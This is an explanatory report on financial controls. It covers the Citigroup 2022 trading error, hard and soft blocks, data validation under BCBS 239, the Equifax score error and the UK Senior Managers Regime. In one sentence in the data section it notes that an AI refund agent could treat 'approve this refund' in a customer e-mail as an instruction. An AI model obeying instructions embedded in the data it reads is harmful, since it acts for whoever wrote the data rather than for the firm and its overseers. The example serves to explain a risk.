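Each year the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and lines of accountability. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it, senior management approves it, and the firm must remedy any deficiencies. The firm also tests whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This assessment is more demanding than the one behind Knight's certificate because it involves several functions and puts the systems under strain, but it still depends on people thinking of the right failure to test for.

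The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) added its own expectations for the British firms it supervises in a 2018 statement, SS5/18. It covers governance, algorithm approval, testing and deployment, inventories and documentation, and risk management and other control functions. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London broker, firms should test their algorithms and risk controls before deployment, revalidate them periodically and keep an auditable record of unresolved problems. Citigroup had many such records, but an enormous order still got through.

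### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup to sell a large number of futures on a world share index. A London trader set out to hedge part of the bank's resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what followed almost second by second.

One of the tools for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into the order management system. The screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth about $444 billion.

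The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system had substituted a price of −1. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed these warnings all at once without reading the full list. A final window gave the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

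Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another seven orders and began to execute the remaining 284, worth $189 billion. It was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which slowed the losses. Other controls suspended 242 of the orders during execution. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 European countries, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell by more than 4% within five minutes. The bank lost $48 million.

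Two teams were supposed to be watching. The team normally responsible was on scheduled leave and had handed over to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen, and did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup. The second team's software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts. That team sent an e-mail at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had stopped, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

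The trader discovered the error. At 09:07 a risk screen showed a rapidly growing short position where the trader expected a long one. The trader tried several times to cancel the orders and succeeded at 09:10:30.

Orders had begun to reach the algorithm at 08:56:40, so Citigroup took about ten minutes to detect the error and another three and a half to decide and act. Three quarters of the delay therefore came before staff saw the problem, whereas at Knight most of it came after. Citigroup lost an average of about $3.5 million a minute. At that rate, the loss would have been about $12 million if the monitoring desk had reacted to the first alerts and the cancellation had still taken three and a half minutes.

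### Warnings that a trader can dismiss

A soft block returns the decision to the person who made the mistake, who usually still believes the order is right. Citigroup's design made this worse by listing minor and extreme breaches together, with the warning about the basket's total value at the bottom. Because of the missing data, that warning did not give the value.

Frequent false alarms also make it reasonable to ignore warnings. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, another trader on the same desk had closed a similar pop-up in November 2020 and explained that it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. If a warning appears 1,000 times a year and indicates a serious error once, a trader who always dismisses it will be right 999 times, and every harmless case will reinforce the habit. Fewer warnings, ranked by size, would help but would not be enough.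 The final window at Citigroup showed a single figure more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader accepted that too.

Soft blocks are useful because traders sometimes need to place unusually large but legitimate trades without waiting for permission, and because each override leaves a record that someone else can examine. But in August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa overrode soft limits appropriately, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market.

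A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had never extended it to London. Other hard blocks were too loose. One allowed an order of up to $2 billion in a single share, a limit the bank cut to $250 million three days after the error. The bank added the missing basket limit within two weeks, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the nine-year delay.

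Even a hard block protects a firm only if traders cannot change it. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a maximum order value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. They raised the limit in 31 of those changes. Under RTS 6, a firm may release an order that its controls have blocked only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A second person can also be wrong, but is more likely to question a number that someone else has typed.

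The two regulators' fines totalled £61,646,200 after a 30% discount for settling early, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*. The PRA's share was £33.88 million, in what the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) described as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA considered the failings especially serious because it had repeatedly criticised the London firm's trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own auditors and compliance staff. But it acknowledged that the firm had fixed a significant majority of the problems those staff and auditors had identified, and had kept the regulator informed. American regulators had separately ordered Citigroup's main bank to improve its data in 2020.

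An earlier incident at Citigroup had shown that a control could be missing without anyone knowing. In January 2021 the bank switched off some duplicate checks in its order router, and a software bug disabled others, including the control that detected repeated orders. That May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring teams, who received no alert because the control that should have produced it was off. By the time staff cancelled the parent order, the router had generated more than a million child orders. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, and a test covering the full path of an order might have found the missing control.

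### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade checks, and that their annual self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Most had complete inventories of their algorithms. The weaknesses mostly concerned responsibility. Some inventories did not specify who was approved to operate an algorithm, and some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and some had little technical understanding of how the algorithms were developed.

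The review created no new rules. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, confirmed that the regulator had required two firms to give attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will put matters right.

The EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), issued more detailed advice in February 2026. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a 2024 exercise in which national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade checks. That exercise followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The crash coincided with Citigroup's erroneous sales. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on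 Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is not binding, but it clearly implies that a warning a trader can dismiss cannot replace a hard block.

ESMA also addresses AI, which RTS 6 does not mention. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, firms should consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. Linklaters adds that firms should be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. The FSB lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI.

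### When stopping does harm

Stopping an algorithm quickly is not always safe. Citigroup's trader was hedging an exposure of about $1.075 billion to share prices, which the client's trade had left with the bank. If someone had halted all the desk's orders and the market had then fallen by 1%, the bank would have lost nearly $11 million on the unhedged exposure, about as much as it lost in three minutes of mistaken selling. As a rough rule, a firm should halt a system when it expects to lose more by letting it run than by being unable to trade. That comparison was easy at Knight, where the orders served no purpose, but it is much harder when an algorithm is behaving oddly and may still be reducing the firm's risk.

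Halting an algorithm can also harm other investors. The FCA notes that algorithmic trading firms are a major source of liquidity in many of the most actively traded markets. Other investors therefore rely on them to buy and sell. If many firms set similar limits, a sharp price fall can halt their systems together. With fewer buyers left, prices fall further and trigger more limits. Something like this happened on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, found that many automated systems had paused as prices moved and that some firms had then withdrawn from the market.

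These are good reasons to plan a halt carefully, but not to leave a faulty system connected. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. A firm can cancel only one algorithm's orders, or block orders that would increase a position while allowing those that reduce it. Some proposals for shutting down AI agents in stages follow similar reasoning. Partial halts need more preparation than a single switch, because staff must know in advance which orders are hedges and which positions belong to the faulty system. Knight's staff could not even identify the source of the trades in their account.

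The fear of halting too often also affects where firms set their limits. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a share if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, as the COVID pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. That was defensible, since the tighter limit could have interrupted many legitimate trades. But nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in May 2022, during which the algorithm suspended only eight of the 284 orders. The FCA concluded that the old threshold would have suspended more of them and reduced the amount sold. If the change had carried an expiry date, someone would have had to decide, once markets had calmed, whether the bank still needed it.

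## Checking the data, 2013 to 2026: risk reports, credit files and drifting inputs

Citigroup's trader checked the size of the basket in May 2022, but the figure on the screen was useless because a price feed had failed and the software had substituted −1 for the missing prices. Firms try to prevent such errors through data validation, a term they use for three different kinds of check.

A source check establishes whether a value is true. If a credit file shows that an applicant missed a payment, someone has to look at outside evidence, such as her bank statements, because the database alone cannot confirm that she missed it. A transfer check establishes whether the value reached the model unchanged. Staff compare the number of records sent with the number received, reconcile totals, and look for missing values and wrong units. A drift check establishes whether today's applicants still resemble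 the people whose records the developers used to build the model. It compares whole populations, so it reveals almost nothing about any one applicant.

| Check | A fault it can find | A fault it misses | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The bureau put a stranger's missed payment on the file | Software misreads a correct income | The business unit that enters the data, or the supplier |
| Transfer | Software reads a monthly income of £2,400 as a yearly one | The stranger's missed payment, copied perfectly | The IT department, or the data owner for the feed |
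| Drift | The lender starts advertising to students, and its applicants become much younger | A few wrong files among thousands | The model's developers or a monitoring team, with validators reviewing their work |

Errors often go unnoticed where one owner's responsibility ends and another's begins. For example, software calculates a variable such as "payments missed in the past two years" from dozens of raw entries. The IT department can show that the raw entries arrived intact, and the model team tends to accept the calculated variable without checking it. If a firm assigns owners to data feeds but not to the calculations made from them, nobody is responsible for errors in those calculations. If a supplier calculates the variable, the lender may not see the raw entries.

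### The Basel Committee's principles

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree common standards for banks, addressed some of these gaps in January 2013 with its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. Bankers call the document BCBS 239, after its publication number. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not add up their risks quickly or accurately. To find out how much it would lose if a large company failed, a bank might have to combine one subsidiary's loans with another's derivatives, when each had spelled the company's name differently.

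Under the principles, the board reviews and approves the bank's arrangements for risk data, makes sure they have enough money and staff, and knows what its reports leave out. The Committee also wants people with expertise in IT, data and reporting to validate these arrangements independently and separately from internal audit. The business owner of the data makes sure that front-office staff enter them correctly and keep them current. Business and IT owners, working with risk managers, are responsible for controls throughout the life of the data. These requirements also apply to work the bank outsources.

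To keep its risk data accurate, a bank should control it as strictly as its accounting data and reconcile the two where appropriate. It should aim for a single authoritative source for each type of risk, and may use spreadsheets only with effective controls, which JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had lacked a year earlier. To be complete, the data should cover every material exposure, including those off the balance sheet, and the bank should explain any exceptions. How quickly the data must be available depends on how fast the risk can change, and in a crisis managers may need some figures within the day.

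These aims can conflict, since a bank that needs a total within an hour may have to estimate part of it. The Committee accepts such compromises in exceptional circumstances, provided they do not materially affect decisions about risk and the decision-makers know about them. Supervisors can test a bank by asking at short notice for its exposure to one country or industry, for example. This is a better test than reading the bank's policies, because the bank cannot prepare the answer in advance.

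Data lineage is the record of where a data item came from and how it was changed on the way to a decision. The Committee did not give lineage its own principle, but reconciling a report with its sources is hard without it. If a report puts the bank's lending to property companies at £4.2 billion and the ledgers add up to £4.6 billion, lineage lets an analyst trace the figure back to the system that dropped £400 million.

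BCBS 239 covers risk reports and the main models behind them, such as value at risk. It was not written for individual credit decisions, and a bank could satisfy every principle and still refuse an applicant whose credit file wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment.

### Two banks out of 31

The Basel Committee wrote 11 principles for banks and three for supervisors, and gave the largest international banks until January 2016 to comply. Its *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) found that only two of 31 banks complied fully as of June 2022, and that no single principle was fully met by every bank. Three banks had complied fully at the end of 2017, according to the Risk.net article *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation*, and the Committee found none at the end of 2018.

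The figure of two out of 31 makes the banks look worse than they are. Supervisors marked each bank from 1 to 4 on every principle, and a single 3, meaning only minor work remained, was enough to exclude a bank from the count. Most banks got a 3 or a 4 on most principles. If a bank had an 80% chance of a 4 on each of the 11 principles, independently of the others, it would get a 4 on all of them less than 9% of the time, so only two or three banks in 31 would pass. Real marks are not independent, but the example shows how strict the measure is.

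The trend is a better reason for concern. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC in which the average mark rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. Marks for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports fell. The Committee thought stricter supervision might explain some of the changes, since closer inspection finds more problems. It also blamed the banks, whose improvement programmes often received too little funding and attention from boards. Many banks still relied on old, fragmented systems, and several lacked complete data lineage.

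The Basel Committee has not published a newer count. Its *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter issued in January, describes continuing difficulties but does not rate individual banks. In April, Kutler was still citing two out of 31. The European Central Bank has made risk data aggregation and reporting a supervisory priority and threatens to take stronger measures against banks that do not improve.

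### Citibank's data orders

American regulators had already gone much further with Citibank, Citigroup's main bank. On 7 October 2020 the OCC fined it $400 million. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also issued orders to improve data, risk management and internal controls. Citigroup's *Form 8-K* (2020) reproduces the orders in full.

The OCC found that for several years Citibank had lacked a data governance programme suited to its size and complexity. The bank's data contained errors, and it had failed to produce timely and accurate reports for managers and regulators. It had also been unable to draw up and carry out a comprehensive plan to fix these problems. Its board received inadequate reports on data quality, which made it harder for directors to insist on improvement. Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to Banking Dive, the OCC's order stemmed partly from a $900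 million payment that Citi staff had manually sent by mistake to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon.

The OCC told Citibank to compare its data processes with its needs and submit a plan for the agency's agreement, but did not set a maximum number of errors. The plan had to name the people responsible for each correction, set milestones, reduce manual entry and establish which sources were authoritative. The bank also had to list the spreadsheets and similar tools that staff had built for themselves, and use fewer of them. The Federal Reserve asked Citigroup to describe the finished programme, explain how it would demonstrate that the data were timely and accurate, and keep temporary controls in place until the programme was finished.

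The regulators judged progress mainly against this plan. A committee made up mostly of outside directors had to report every quarter, using "accurate and meaningful" measures of data quality. Internal audit had to assess the work each year and identify the root causes of any significant deficiencies. These reports go to examiners and are not public, so outsiders can see whether the regulators are satisfied but not how many errors remain.

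In July 2024 the OCC fined Citibank another $75 million. Its *Consent Order* (2024) found that the bank had taken steps to comply but had not made "sufficient and sustainable progress". The bank also had no processes to monitor how data problems affected its regulatory reports. Without them, a bank may know of many errors and still be unable to tell a supervisor which published figures are wrong. The Federal Reserve fined Citigroup $60.6 million, according to regreport.info's *Shortcomings in data, risk management earn 4th largest Citibank/Citigroup $135.6 million* (2024), bringing the total to about $136 million. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, acknowledged "meaningful progress overall" but saw persistent weaknesses, particularly in data, according to FinTech Futures' *US regulators fine Citigroup $136m*.

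The OCC's *Amendment to the October 7, 2020 Consent Order*, issued the same day, gave the regulator some control over Citibank's dividends. Before declaring a dividend, the bank had to determine whether it was devoting enough resources to the repairs. It could still pay its parent enough to meet the parent's debts and other fixed obligations. The restriction was probably a stronger incentive than the fine, which was small for a bank with nearly $1.7 trillion in assets.

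The OCC withdrew the amendment on 18 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025). American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* reported that the OCC no longer considered the amendment necessary for the bank's safety and soundness, but the agency left the 2020 order in force. In October 2026 Citigroup hoped to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 to persuade regulators to lift the remaining orders, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

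Then, in November 2026, Reuters reported that Citigroup's European trading unit had understated its risk-weighted assets by $35 billion after recording some trades wrongly, according to Butcher's *This could be good news for Citi people*. Risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank must hold. At the basic international minimum of 8%, another $35 billion would require $2.8 billion more capital. Citigroup told Reuters that it had immediately restored the unit's capital buffers and that the unit had met its regulatory minimums throughout. In early December regulators told Citigroup that they would not lift the orders until it made more progress, according to PYMNTS's *US Regulators Keep Citi Under Consent Orders Due to Data Reporting Issues* (2026).

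### Three weeks of wrong scores at Equifax

Citibank controlled the systems it had to repair, but a lender that buys credit scores depends on calculations it cannot see. Equifax, one of the three nationwide American credit bureaus, sent lenders some incorrect scores from 17 March to 6 April 2022. A coding error had caused one of its older systems to miscalculate variables used in the scores, such as the age of a person's oldest account and the number of recent credit inquiries. The error did not affect the credit reports themselves.

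Equifax said that most scores did not change and that fewer than 300,000 people's scores moved by 25 points or more. It expected that only a small number of them had received a different credit decision. The company had an interest in a low estimate, and outsiders could not easily check it because the decisions were scattered among many lenders. A 25-point error can lead to an automatic refusal, for example when a lender's minimum score is 620 and an applicant with a true score of 640 has a reported score of 615.

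The applicant, the lender and its validators could all have missed the miscalculated score. The applicant could have asked for her credit report and found nothing wrong with it. The lender's transfer check would have passed, because the score arrived exactly as Equifax had sent it. The lender's validators might have tested the score thoroughly the year before, when the calculation was correct.

Buying scores from more than one bureau would have given a lender some protection. American mortgage lenders commonly bought scores from all three bureaus and used the middle one. Suppose an applicant's scores should have been 700, 710 and 720, and Equifax's error turned the 720 into 670. The middle score would have fallen only from 710 to 700. Equifax's score would also have been 30 and 40 points below the other two, which is a useful warning if it keeps happening. But many lenders making car loans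 or issuing credit cards bought from a single bureau. They could have compared existing customers' scores with those of the previous month, though this works only if someone is looking for sudden jumps.

Equifax was much better placed than any lender to catch the error. It had the raw records and the code, so it could have run the old and new versions on the same files and investigated every score that changed. A lender is still responsible for its own refusals, but it would have needed luck or an unusually careful monitoring team to find this error before Equifax did.

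The error became widely known only in August 2022. Nydia Jenkins, a consumer in Florida, then brought a proposed class action alleging that her score had been 130 points too low and that she had lost a car loan as a result. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, fined Equifax $15 million. Most of the case concerned how Equifax had investigated consumers' disputes about their credit reports, but the CFPB also found that flawed code had led to inaccurate scores. The fine was unrelated to the 2017 theft of about 147 million people's data from Equifax, which led to a much larger settlement.

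### Measuring drift

Lenders often check for drift with the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide the applicants in the development sample into bins, by score or by a single variable such as income, and then compare the share in each bin with the share among recent applicants:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose that the developers chose four score bins, each containing 25% of their sample, and that recent applicants have moved towards the lowest scores.

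| Score bin | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |

The total is about 0.13. No contribution can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. The formula is undefined if a bin is empty, so staff usually merge an empty bin with its neighbour.

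Lenders usually treat a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 as stable, one between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and a higher one as a major change that calls for a review of the model. Some use 0.20 as the upper threshold. These rules of thumb ignore sample size. If the population has not changed and the development sample is very large, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of recent applicants. With ten bins and 100 applicants, this is 0.09, and chance alone will push the PSI above 0.10 about a third of the time. With 100,000 applicants, a PSI of 0.05 is certainly a real change, even though lenders would usually treat it as stable.

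The index also does not show whether a change is harmful. If the shares in the example were reversed, with 40% of applicants in the highest bin and 15% in the lowest, the PSI would still be 0.13, though the lender would probably welcome that change.

The PSI could easily fail to detect an error like Equifax's. Suppose that 3% of a lender's applicants wrongly fall from the second bin to the lowest, so that the shares become 28, 22, 25 and 25%. The PSI is about 0.007, far below any threshold, yet the lender has misjudged 300 of every 10,000 applicants. If software made the worse error of attaching every applicant's income to someone else's application, each bin would still contain the same number of people and the PSI for income would be zero.

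The index also misses labels that are wrong in the same way as before. A label is the recorded outcome, such as "defaulted", that a model learns to predict. Suppose a bank's collections staff have always recorded customers as defaulters when they were disputing a bill. A model trained on these records assigns a high risk to similar customers. New records contain the same mistake, so the PSI stays close to zero. Back-testing does not reveal the mistake either, because it compares the model's estimates with the same faulty labels. To find the mistake, someone has to read a sample of the files.

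In a recession, applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before, but more of them lose their jobs and default. The PSI for these variables barely moves, and the bank discovers the change only when it compares predicted with actual defaults, often a year or more after it made the loans. The index is still useful because it is easy to calculate, needs no repayment data and gives an early warning of large shifts. But a monitoring report that contains only a low PSI is weak evidence that the data are right.

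### How far back a firm can trace its data

One of the practices the FSB proposed in June 2026 combines all these checks. Firms would document where data came from and whether they are authentic, and classify them by sensitivity and by permitted and prohibited uses. They would assess quality after cleaning and labelling the data but before deployment, and then monitor for drift. Responsibility should be clear whether the data are the firm's own, public or bought. A firm that records each step has the lineage it needs to find the cause of a later fault.

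The FSB adds some concerns specific to AI. A firm that trains one model on data generated by another should first check that data for invented content. Data can affect an AI agent's actions as well as its estimates. An agent that handles refunds might read "approve this refund" in a customer's e-mail and treat it as an instruction. A conventional transfer check would find nothing wrong with the e-mail, because it arrived exactly as the customer wrote it.

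Banks object that complete lineage costs too much. The Basel Committee accepted in its 2026 newsletter that lineage takes a lot of work to establish and maintain, because banks have old systems and the routes that data take keep changing. If a bank has 50,000 data fields and needs two working days to trace each one, tracing them all would take one person more than 450 years, and many of the results would be out of date by the end. But a lending model with 30 variables might draw on only 150 of those fields, which would take 300 working days. A bank that can't trace every field should therefore still start with those used by its most important models.

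The objection is much stronger for AI models that a firm buys. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that vendors may withhold the code, data or methods behind their products. It still wants banks to understand the data used to develop a vendor's model and to monitor the model's results, though this guidance does not cover generative AI. Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and even the vendor generally cannot trace an answer to particular documents. The FSB suggests that firms without access to a vendor's data examine the vendor's data governance and quality controls instead. That is reasonable, but it can easily turn into accepting the vendor's assurances, as most British firms already do. Firms can get more independent evidence by testing the product on their own cases, where staff know the right answers.

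A firm can still record what it sent to the vendor's model, which version was used, what came back and what it decided as a result. In 2022, a lender with such records could have responded to Equifax's error by listing every applicant it had scored in those three weeks and requesting corrected scores, although the records would not have helped it discover the error any sooner.

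## Naming a responsible manager, 2016 to 2026

Such records can show what a lender's software did, but not which manager should have prevented the fault. The UK requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to assign that responsibility in advance. Under its Senior Managers Regime, regulators approve each senior manager, who is personally answerable to them for a defined area of the firm.

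The regime is a response to the financial crisis and to the rigging of LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained in its report, *Changing Banking for Good*, that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Hickman's *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (2022) reports that all the commission's witnesses agreed that bank culture had to change. Parliament legislated in December 2013. The FCA and the PRA applied the regime to banks from March 2016, to insurers from December 2018 and to most other firms from December 2019.

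### How the regime assigns responsibility

A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to one of the regime's senior roles. Each role has a number. The chief risk officer is SMF4, for example, and the head of operations and technology is usually SMF24. SMF18, "other overall responsibility", is for an executive who is the most senior person in charge of an area but holds no other listed role.

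The firm sends the regulators a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. It must also keep a management responsibilities map, a single document showing how these responsibilities and the reporting lines fit together. By comparing the two, an examiner can find areas assigned to nobody or to two people. Under this requirement, JPMorgan would have had to name the executive responsible for the value-at-risk model in its Chief Investment Office, but this would not have ensured that the executive checked the spreadsheets.

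The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager in two ways. The first is the statutory duty of responsibility. The regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The 2013 legislation put the burden of proof on the manager, but Parliament moved it to the regulator in 2016. The second is the regulators' conduct rules, which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure their business is under effective control and complies with regulatory requirements.

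Neither route makes a manager liable just because something went wrong, but a manager cannot avoid responsibility by saying that a predecessor approved the system. Suppose a head of lending approves a credit model in 2023 and leaves in 2025, and the model starts rejecting creditworthy applicants in 2026. Her successor is responsible for lending when the harm occurs, so the regulator will ask what he did to check how the model was performing. Firms must therefore take reasonable steps to give incoming senior managers the information they need for the job.

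### Which manager answers for which system

The list of roles has no entry for a credit model or a trading algorithm. Who is responsible depends on what the system does and how the firm divides its business, so the following is only a typical arrangement.

| System | Senior manager most likely to answer | Others who may share responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model | The head of the lending business | The chief risk officer, for the controls on models, and the head of operations, for the technology |
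| Trading algorithm | The head of the trading business | The chief risk officer, for limits and independent monitoring |
| Outsourced system | The head of operations or technology | The head of each business that depends on the system |

The people who approve and monitor individual trading algorithms usually rank below senior managers. Their employer, rather than the regulator, must certify that they are fit for the work. The UK model risk principles for banks, SS1/23, also call for a senior manager with overall responsibility for a bank's models.

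Disputes are likely over the last column of the table. Addleshaw Goddard thinks a business head is unlikely to avoid responsibility by pointing to the managers in charge of technology and risk. A head of lending answers for how the bank treats applicants, whether people or software make the decisions. This is sensible, because otherwise a business could shed responsibility for a decision by automating it. But three managers may then have to answer for one faulty credit model, and each may assume, as people did at JPMorgan, that someone else is checking it.

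Australia deals with shared responsibility more directly. If two executives hold the same responsibility under its Financial Accountability Regime, they are jointly accountable. The regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Like the British regime, it requires named executives to take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches, and larger firms must file statements and maps of who is accountable for what. Firms must generally hold back at least 40% of an accountable executive's variable pay for four years, and must reduce it if the executive fails in these duties.

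### A supplier's letter at TSB

Carlos Abarca was the first manager whom regulators punished for breaking the senior manager conduct rules, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. He had been chief information officer of TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 over the bank's move to a new computer platform five years earlier. Although the case concerned a system launch, not an automated decision, it is still the best guide to what regulators consider reasonable when a manager relies on a supplier's assurance. Many firms now accept AI systems on the basis of such assurances.

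When the Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015, TSB still used the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Sabadell wanted to move TSB to a British version of its own platform, which its technology subsidiary, SABIS, was to build, test and run. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain before he joined TSB, so he was now supervising former colleagues, and it is harder to be sceptical of people one has worked with. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca contains no finding of dishonesty or lack of integrity.

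There was little doubt that Abarca was the manager to ask about the migration. He held the SMF18 role, and his statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. TSB's risk register named him as owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. He shared responsibility for complying with the PRA's outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

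Abarca had plenty of warning. TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 he and other executives reported that some of the faults were defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. That month the chief risk officer warned the board that TSB still could not tell how much risk it faced from SABIS and its suppliers. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contract with them for this work.

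On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. SABIS said that some tests would take another week or so, but that it was "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. Only the day before, it had asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm in writing that they were ready. Three had already done so, and the fourth did on 10 April. Most of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

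Abarca did not check whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' replies. He did not ask the suppliers, through SABIS, for further formal confirmation before the final decision on 18 April, or ask SABIS for a new letter once the remaining tests were complete. He also did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the trouble with the early services. On 17 April, he signed a statement to the board with one paragraph on SABIS, in which he repeated the company's expectation that it would be ready and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's main document for the decision ran to 972 pages, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

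The decision to proceed was also the last practical chance to stop, because TSB essentially could not go back to the Lloyds platform once it had moved its customers. The bank made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

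TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The FCA and the PRA together fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England's announcement of the penalty for Abarca, the former information head. The PRA set his penalty at 15% of the £777,357 he had earned in the 2017–18 tax year, or £116,600, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early, so he paid about five and a half weeks' income.

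### What he should have done

The PRA objected mainly that the letter and the suppliers' replies were partly expressions of "good intention or expectations". A manager deciding whether to launch a system needs to know which tests it has passed, which it has failed and which nobody has run yet, whereas "We will be ready" is only a forecast. The letter also could not have included the results of the last tests, which finished on the day Abarca relied on it, 12 days after it was written.

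Abarca was careful in some respects. He had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, and the PRA accepts that he believed the bank would not go ahead until it was ready. Outside consultants had written more than 40 reports on the programme, and the bank's risk and audit functions had given the board their opinions. With so many reviewers, a manager could reasonably have thought that somebody would have said so if SABIS was not ready.

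It is also uncertain how much another letter would have helped. The technical problems came largely from the configuration, capacity and coding of the new systems, and SABIS might have just repeated that it was confident. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not have to prove that a particular question would have prevented the disruption. It judged his conduct by what he could have known and done at the time, and found it "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. This is a fair way to judge managers, because nobody can test what would have happened if they had acted differently.

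### The argument over a senior manager for AI

One executive was in charge of TSB's single migration, but a bank may use AI in dozens of departments. In October 2022 the UK regulators asked in discussion paper DP5/22, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), whether to create a dedicated senior management role or responsibility for AI. Most respondents opposed this, according to feedback the regulators published a year later. They thought that existing structures were adequate and that responsibility belonged with the businesses that used the technology. Some wanted guidance on what reasonable steps would mean for AI. The regulators did not create the role, and told Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2025 that it was still unnecessary.

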